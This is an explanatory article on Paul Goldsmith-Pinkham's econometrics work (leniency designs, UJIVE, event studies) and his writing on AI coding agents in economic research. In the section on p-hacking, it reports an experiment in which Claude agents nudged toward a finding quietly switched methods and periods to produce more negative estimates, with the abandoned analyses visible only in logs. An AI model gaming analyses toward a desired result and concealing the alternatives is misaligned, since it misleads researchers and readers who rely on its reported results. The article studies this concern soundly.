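Economists now use the same design to study bail, foster care, medical treatment and patents. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) is a practical guide to it, written for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The design relies on the usual assumptions for an instrument, although assignment may be as good as random only among judges available in the same court and year. A patent examiner who gave firms useful advice would violate these assumptions by affecting the outcome other than through the decision. An unusually quick examiner might also violate them, because a fast answer spares a firm months of uncertainty.

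Even when these assumptions hold, the standard method, two-stage least squares, can be biased. It predicts each decision from the judge's identity and uses the prediction as the instrument. Without controls, the prediction is the judge's approval rate. But each case counts toward its own judge's rate. If a judge hears only five cases, each approval adds 20 percentage points. A filer in good financial health, whom any judge would approve, therefore makes the judge look more lenient. Measured leniency becomes related to the filers' health, and the estimate moves back toward that of an ordinary regression.

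This bias depends on the F statistic, a measure of how strongly the judges together predict decisions. Under simplifying assumptions, it roughly equals the bias of ordinary regression divided by the average F. If ordinary regression overstates an effect by 20 points and the average F is 4, two-stage least squares still overstates it by about 5 points. Studies with many judges often have a low F, even when the judges differ substantially.

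To remove this bias, many researchers leave each case out when calculating its judge's approval rate. They then usually adjust for the court and year, which amounts to subtracting the average rate of the judges who could have heard the case. That average still includes the case, so the bias comes back, typically in the opposite direction. With 100 judges, 50 controls and an average F of 4, by the guide's formula, this bias is four-fifths the size of the bias from two-stage least squares.

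Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend UJIVE, the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator, which Kolesár proposed in 2013. It first adjusts the judge indicators for the controls, then uses all cases except the one in question to estimate how lenient each judge is relative to the other possible judges. They also advise against the common practice of grouping cases by judge when calculating standard errors. No grouping is needed if the court assigns each case separately, but researchers should group cases by day if one judge takes all of a day's cases.

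### When judges disagree about who deserves approval

Suppose one patent examiner values novelty and another values usefulness. Each would approve some applications that the other would reject, so moving a firm's application to the more lenient examiner could turn an approval into a rejection. The effect of a patent on such firms would enter the estimate with a negative weight. In the worst case, the estimate could be negative even if patents helped every firm.

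Guido Imbens and Angrist ruled this out in 1994 with an assumption called monotonicity, which requires all examiners to rank applications in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for approval. This assumption is hard to believe. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which differences in skill explained about 40 percent of the variation in leniency, and less skilled doctors presumably make mistakes that change the ranking. A weaker condition is enough to avoid negative weights. For each applicant, the examiners who would approve the application must be more lenient on average than those who would reject it.

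Researchers can test this condition by using UJIVE to estimate the share of the borderline applicants who had some characteristic, such as venture capital funding. An estimate well below 0 or above 100 percent would be impossible if the assumptions held. The test is easy to run, but its authors acknowledge that it will probably catch only gross violations.

Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, offer a more demanding test that uses all the relevant information in the data. Applied to data from an earlier study by Megan Stevenson, it rejected the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reply that tests of this kind examine the stricter assumption, which can fail without much harm to the estimate. They cite research on judges who sit in panels and so rule on the same cases. These judges often violated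 the stricter assumption, but not by enough to cause substantial bias. That is encouraging for court studies, but examiners in other fields rarely decide the same case, so nobody can check their disagreements directly.

### A worked example with patents

The guide recommends five steps: justify the controls and standard errors from how assignment works, check that examiners received similar cases, estimate the effect, test monotonicity, and compare the borderline cases with everyone else. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues demonstrate the steps on a 2020 study in which Joan Farre-Mensa, Deepak Hegde and Alexander Ljungqvist examined whether a startup's first patent leads to more innovation. The data cover 32,514 first-time applications, of which the US patent office approved 65 percent.

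Seven of eight characteristics showed no statistically significant imbalance between examiners at the 5 percent level. But some of these checks are uninformative. Approval by the Japanese patent office would be a good indicator of an application's quality, but it is available for only 1,206 applications, and the standard error exceeds 1 for an outcome that is either 0 or 1.

The estimated effects of approval, in percentage points with standard errors in parentheses, were:

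| Outcome | UJIVE | Two-stage least squares | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any later application | 17.3 (5.5) | 23.2 (1.6) | 23.4 (0.6) |
| Any later approved application | 25.9 (5.0) | 24.0 (1.4) | 22.3 (0.5) |
| Any citation to later patents | 18.3 (4.9) | 17.3 (1.4) | 16.4 (0.5) |

Approval leads to more innovation under all three methods. The two-stage estimates lie between the other two here, as the theory predicts, and in five of the six outcomes in the full analysis. But most of the differences are well within UJIVE's margin of error, so this example is weak evidence of bias in the estimates themselves. The change in precision is much clearer, as UJIVE's standard errors are more than three times as large. This is because the standard method leaves out much of the uncertainty about how lenient each examiner is.

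Borderline applicants resembled the rest in most respects. The European Patent Office approved about 20 percent of those who also applied there, compared with 37 percent overall. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if borderline applications were somewhat weaker.

### What a share price would have done

Judge studies rely on random assignment, which studies of share prices seldom have. When a company announces a merger, economists estimate the effect from the abnormal return, the difference between what the company's shares earned and what they would have earned without the news. To predict the return without the news, they usually use a factor model. They measure how the shares moved with the overall market, and perhaps a few other factors, before the event, and assume that the relationship continued.

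Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that this generally gives the wrong answer if the model omits a factor, unless the event hits companies at random. Financial economists have never agreed on the right factors, so some error is almost certain. How much it matters depends on the study. Suppose a bank's shares move by 1.5 percent for each 1 percent move in the market, but the model says 1.2 percent. The mistake adds 0.15 percentage points to the abnormal return when the market rises by 0.5 percent, and 1.8 points when it rises by 6 percent. Errors also accumulate over time, so an omitted factor worth 0.3 percent a month would create a false effect of about 11 percent in three years.

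They propose synthetic control methods, which build a comparison from companies that did not experience the event. One version chooses a portfolio of these companies' shares whose past returns closely match those of the affected companies. Researchers don't need to identify the factors, because shares that respond to them in the same way should have similar returns. The method assumes that such a portfolio exists and that the shares' exposure to the factors stays constant. An event that changes how a company's shares move with the market would violate the second assumption.

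Studies that measure what an investor would have earned by buying and holding can mislead even with a good match on average returns. A share that rises by 20 percent and then falls by 20 percent has an average return of zero but loses 4 percent of its value. A diversified portfolio that stays flat has the same average return but loses nothing. Subtracting the portfolio's buy-and-hold return from the share's suggests that the event cost shareholders 4 percent, even if it had no effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu therefore recommend working with average returns.

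They re-examined four topics, including a finding by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that companies with ties to Timothy Geithner gained when news broke in 2008 that he would become Treasury Secretary. Daily returns exceeded 6 percent on several of the event days, and the gains disappeared with synthetic methods. The choice of method made no difference to the short-run effect of joining the S&P 500 index, because companies were added on many apparently random dates and the errors averaged out. But the rise in their shares before the announcement, which some had attributed to investors buying early, also disappeared with synthetic methods. For companies that bought others, estimates of the losses over several years depended heavily on the model.

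The last test used a more credible benchmark. When two companies bid for the same target in a close contest, the loser is a natural comparison for the winner. Factor models failed to reproduce the results of this comparison, and the evidence for synthetic methods was weak. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu conclude that long-run studies should look for comparisons like this one instead of relying on any model of returns, while the traditional method remains reliable for short periods and randomly timed events.

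## Teaching, public writing and AI tools in economic research

Goldsmith-Pinkham teaches a PhD course at Yale in applied empirical methods, including Bartik instruments. In January 2021 he set up a public page for its materials on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and track changes, so people can follow the course without enrolling. By October 2024, 1,921 GitHub users had bookmarked the page and 581 had copied it, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms. Good First Issue, a similar directory, listed 2,208 bookmarks and 668 copies in 2026.

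He also writes a free newsletter, *A Causal Affair*, on "Causal Inference, Coding and Consumer Finance". It had 20 issues in about four years, according to the newsletter directory Reletter. Five of those came out within about two months in the spring of 2026, and four of the five were about AI. The other disputed a newspaper's suggestion that college students typically spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on tuition.

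Goldsmith-Pinkham has also studied Economics Job Market Rumors (EJMR), an anonymous forum where economists share job news and often post abuse. In *Anonymity and Identity Online*, Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen (2024) showed that the way the site generated usernames revealed posters' IP addresses. Using only public data, they recovered 47,630 addresses and linked them to 66.1 percent of posts.

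### Coding agents and the video series

A researcher who uses a chatbot in a web browser has to copy its code, run it, and paste any error message back. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files and write and run code, so it can see errors and try again without help. The software that supplies these tools is called a harness; Anthropic's is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. In *Getting Started with Claude Code*, Goldsmith-Pinkham says the change is like having a technically skilled person sit beside you instead of exchanging emails with them.

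Every time the user sends a message, the harness sends the model the whole history of the session, called the context, which includes the files it has read and the output of its code. The model tends to do worse as the context grows. Goldsmith-Pinkham's rule of thumb is that performance depends on the square of the context's correctness, times its completeness, divided by its size. By this rule, a wrong file does more harm than a missing one. He advises researchers to have the agent write its plans and progress to files, then start a new session that reads them. In the spring of 2026 he put the limit on Claude's context at about 200,000 tokens, or 150,000 words. By July he put it at a million tokens and thought the problem had probably eased.

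Markus' Academy published the first post on Goldsmith-Pinkham's eight-part video series on March 29, 2026. In the early episodes, he had Claude Code find and plot census data on home ownership, extract the tariff risks that companies mention in their annual reports, and build a database of mortgage lending by county. Later episodes cover writing, reusable instructions called skills, and limits on what an agent may do. In the last episode, he showed how to check an agent's work by replicating Jay Ritter's results on how shares perform after a company goes public. According to Markus' Academy, his main rule in that episode is that every number in a draft should come from the code rather than the AI's memory.

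Goldsmith-Pinkham warns in the series that anything the agent reads goes to Anthropic. He tells researchers to keep confidential data away from it and suggests not showing Claude anything they wouldn't put on Dropbox. In *Part 38* of his own series on Claude Code, Scott Cunningham, an economist at Baylor University, recommended the videos as the best available resource for learning to use it in empirical research.

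### What gets cheaper and what gets scarcer

Goldsmith-Pinkham set out his general view of AI in research in *Research in the Time of AI* (March 2026). He divides a research project into eight stages, from finding an idea to publicizing the finished paper, and argues that AI shortens each stage without replacing the whole process. Getting from an idea to data might take an afternoon instead of a week, so a researcher can try more ideas and drop the weak ones sooner.

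AI tools lower the value of what Goldsmith-Pinkham calls execution skills, such as writing code, cleaning data and implementing estimators. He includes his own skills, since someone with AI can now roughly reproduce much of what he spent eight years learning after his PhD. Judgment becomes more valuable because it is now the bottleneck. He uses "judgment" to mean knowing which questions matter, what makes a research design credible, and when the data are misleading.

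In May 2026 he described research as an O-ring process, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a collection of summaries of Cunningham's newsletter. The economist Michael Kremer named this kind of model after the part that failed in the space shuttle Challenger. The quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others, so perfect code adds nothing to a worthless question but a lot to a good one. Easier execution can therefore make judgment more valuable.

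The essay also answers two fears about the quality of research, one of which is that researchers will churn out low-quality papers. Goldsmith-Pinkham accepts that tenure and promotion give them a reason to, and recalls that output jumped when researchers were stuck at home during Covid. He expects concern for reputation to restrain some of them, and says that speed doesn't help a researcher pursuing the wrong question. Although that last point holds for good papers, researchers can still submit bad ones.

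The other fear is p-hacking, trying many analyses and reporting the ones that are statistically significant. If there is no real effect, 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. Goldsmith-Pinkham finds it "extremely worrying" that Claude Code tends to report what share of its regressions are significant. He responds that AI also makes it much easier to re-examine published work, so others will catch p-hacking sooner.

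The evidence supports part of this answer. In *Can AI do replications?*, a test on a study of patenting, two versions of GPT and a reviewing tool called Refine all found a fatal error in the code, which calculated changes over time without first sorting the data by city. But error-free code can also produce a p-hacked result. In an experiment that Personal Learnings summarizes, Cunningham gave 300 Claude agents the same data on minimum wages and nudged some of them toward finding job losses. These agents quietly switched methods and time periods in ways that made the estimates more negative. Rerunning their final code would give the same numbers. Cunningham found the abandoned analyses in the logs that Claude Code keeps, so journals might learn more from requesting the logs than from rerunning the code.

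### A mortgage study in three hours

In *New tools for research in the age of AI*, presented at the NBER Summer Institute in July 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) showed economists what an AI agent could do with an existing study. He chose a 2017 paper by Anthony DeFusco and Andrew Paciorek on how interest rates affect the amount people borrow. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy American mortgages only up to a set size, the conforming limit. Larger loans used to carry higher interest rates, so many people borrowed exactly the limit.

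In essence, the method divides the change in borrowing by the jump in the interest rate. Suppose the rate is 0.2 percentage points higher for loans above the limit, and borrowers respond by cutting their loans by 0.5 percent. A one-point increase would then cut loans by 2.5 percent, which is within the range DeFusco and Paciorek found.

Goldsmith-Pinkham gave the agent a folder with the paper, notes on the data and rules for which loans to include. He then told it, in a three-sentence prompt, to read the notes, download public mortgage records for each year from 2018 to 2024, and count the loans of each size. The agent reproduced the original pattern for 2020. In 2023, the number of loans still spiked 5.3-fold at $726,200, the standard limit that year, but the jump in interest rates had disappeared. The spike moved with the limit every year and appeared at each county's own limit, so it wasn't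 just a preference for round numbers.

This makes the old calculation useless for 2023. If borrowers still cut their loans by 0.5 percent but the rate jumps by only 0.01 percentage points, the formula implies that a one-point increase would cut borrowing by 50 percent. Borrowers must have another reason to stay under the limit. Goldsmith-Pinkham attributes this to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac being more flexible about how much debt a borrower can have relative to income. Applications for loans above the limit were also less likely to succeed, most noticeably in 2020. An agent that only repeated the published steps could have produced a precise but meaningless estimate.

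He then had the agent add newer econometric methods, which give a range for the response because the size of a spike alone doesn't determine it. The agent also used the original paper's model to simulate a 20 percent cut in the limit. The exercise took about three hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham said it was easy because the agent was following existing work, and that thinking of new questions is much harder. He also already knew household finance, so a newcomer to the field would probably need longer to get reliable results.

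### Verification debt

Three hours of an AI agent's work can leave a researcher with a lot of code and figures to check. Goldsmith-Pinkham calls the unchecked part verification debt, and says it builds up faster the more a researcher delegates. He runs his own agents in automatic mode, where another AI agent supervises them and he doesn't approve each step, and admits that this leaves him with a lot of verification debt. The researcher is still responsible for an agent's errors, as with a human assistant's, but can't give the agent an incentive to be careful, so monitoring matters more.

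He recommends delegating the most to an agent when its work is easy to check, for example when a simulation has a known answer or another source reports the same total. When checking is difficult, he advises working alongside the agent. He also writes out each task as he would for a research assistant and reviews the agent's proposed changes before accepting them. Written instructions aren't enough, because an agent can fail to follow a rule in a file just as it can fail to follow one in a prompt. Cunningham based the title of a July 30 post, "Prose is not constraints", on this point from the talk.

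In *Returning home update*, also from July 2026, Cunningham explains why the debt is hard to clear. Writing their own code taught researchers where it might be wrong, and those who delegate the coding lose that knowledge. He adds that total errors could rise even if AI makes fewer mistakes per paper. If the share of papers with a serious error fell from 10 to 5 percent while the number of papers tripled, the number of flawed papers would rise by 50 percent.

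### Radiologists with an AI second reader

Doctors have been checking an AI system's work for several years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied how radiologists diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. An American hospital system introduced software that flags suspected clots, starting at its three largest sites in 2019 and reaching all eight by July 2022. The data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans from before and after the software was introduced.

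The radiologists and the software agreed on 96.7 percent of scans, but this figure is not very informative, because about nine in ten scans show no clot. Two readers who each flagged a tenth of the scans at random would agree on 82 percent. The radiologists agreed with 97 percent of the software's negative findings and 84 percent of its positive ones. They rejected 30 percent of the positive findings in the first year but 12 percent by the second.

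The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully, which psychologists call automation bias. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show who was right. Some radiologists rejected about half of the flagged clots, while others rejected almost none.

The average radiologist's monthly scans rose from 5.3 to 10.4, with little change in the time from order to diagnosis or in patients' mortality. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the software improved workflow, perhaps by helping radiologists get to urgent cases sooner. Their data make faster access to urgent cases an unlikely explanation, since for the typical radiologist 99.7 percent of alerts arrived after the scan was open. They acknowledge that staffing changes could also explain the heavier workload. They plan to estimate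 causal effects using the software's staggered introduction and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists, much as the bankruptcy study used the assignment of judges.

### Counting the papers

If AI makes papers easy to produce, submissions could overwhelm journals. Cunningham worked through this scenario, which he called "fan fiction", in *Claude Code 27* on March 2, 2026. About 12,000 active economists submit 39,000 papers a year to 87 journals, which have room for 3,800. If submissions rose fivefold, the acceptance rate would fall from about 10 percent to 2 percent, and editors would have to reject up to 90 percent of papers without review. Each economist would still gain by submitting more, though nearly everyone would end up worse off. He expected noticeable disruption within months.

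By June, Goldsmith-Pinkham had looked for the flood in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*. Paper counts were rising long before AI, so he checked whether they had begun to rise faster:

| New papers | Annual growth, 2022–24 | Annual growth, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% |
| NBER | 5% | 9% |

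arXiv is a public archive of research papers. After two years, growth of 19 percent instead of 14 percent means about 9 percent more new papers, which is far from a fivefold rise. He warns that dating papers by their latest revision creates a false surge, because it counts old papers as new ones.

The exception is SSRN, the main archive for working papers in economics and finance. Its total number of papers grew by about 5 percent a year from 2020 and recently by about 10 percent. These rates are for all the papers SSRN has ever collected, whereas those in the table are for new papers. For the total to grow twice as fast, the number of papers added each year must have at least doubled. Goldsmith-Pinkham calls SSRN his softest evidence because he had to piece it together from a few archived web pages. Still, the case against a flood of papers is weakest for the archive that matters most to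 his field.

Submissions to the American Economic Association's journals have risen recently, especially at two of its applied journals. Submissions to the *American Economic Review* were still below their 2018 peak in 2025. Goldsmith-Pinkham suspects that higher submission fees had held them down. If so, editors might be able to use fees to limit a future surge.

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) extended the arXiv counts to other fields on June 10. The number of papers in the artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but growth elsewhere had picked up only slightly. Established authors appeared on more papers, mainly because teams had grown. Brand also had AI models check 4,800 mathematical proofs and found that errors had, if anything, become more common in 2025. So there was no sign yet that researchers were using AI to write fewer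 but more careful papers.

It may have been too early to see much. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers in February and March and found that 39 percent of the economists used coding agents at least weekly. Agent users had posted about 75 percent more working papers over six months than others in the same field and career stage, but had not submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic sells Claude Code and recruited participants by offering them access to it, and early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. But if the difference is real, journals should receive more submissions as those working papers mature.

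### How long judgment stays scarce

In a March post, *AI One-Shot Papers*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) examined 592 policy evaluations from APE, a University of Zurich project that uses AI to automate the whole process, from start to finished paper. In 64.2 percent of them, the stated method was difference-in-differences or a closely related event study. Nearly 74 percent mentioned difference-in-differences at least three times, compared with about 35 percent of NBER working papers in applied microeconomics. He argues that automated systems use the method so often because it looks mechanical. The calculation is easy, but someone has to judge whether outcomes in the treated and comparison groups would have moved in parallel without the policy.

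Human researchers have also been turning to difference-in-differences. In *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, also from 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham finds that the method accounts for most of the recent spread of causal methods outside applied microeconomics. The AI systems may therefore be exaggerating a pattern they learned from published papers.

APE's papers won between 4.7 and 7.6 percent of comparisons with articles of *American Economic Review* standard, according to Cunningham's March post. That is a low score, but it reflects the AI systems of early 2026. Goldsmith-Pinkham wrote the same month that language models do not replicate judgment, but he added "at least not yet".

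Isaiah Andrews, an econometrician at MIT, made a similar assessment on April 3. Andrews (2026) told his PhD students in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research* that current models were largely bad at taste and at choosing problems, although GPT-5.4 Pro was already much better than he was at proofs in convex analysis. If models keep this weakness, he expects good taste to be well rewarded. But he also considers that they may surpass people at every intellectual task, which would make investments in any skill worth little. He finds it implausible that progress will soon level off. *ECO 7377*, a note for a PhD course on AI and economic research, presents his advice alongside Goldsmith-Pinkham's essay.

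In July 2026 Goldsmith-Pinkham still thought that new ideas were the hard part, and described language models as "really good at being derivative". But in that year's NBER Methods Lecture, *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) covered ways to use AI to generate hypotheses. They noted that in other fields algorithms were already proposing conjectures as well as proving them, and finding patterns that researchers had missed. This weakens the claim that ideas must come from people. It challenges his point about judgment less, because someone still has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, though AI systems may learn to do that too.
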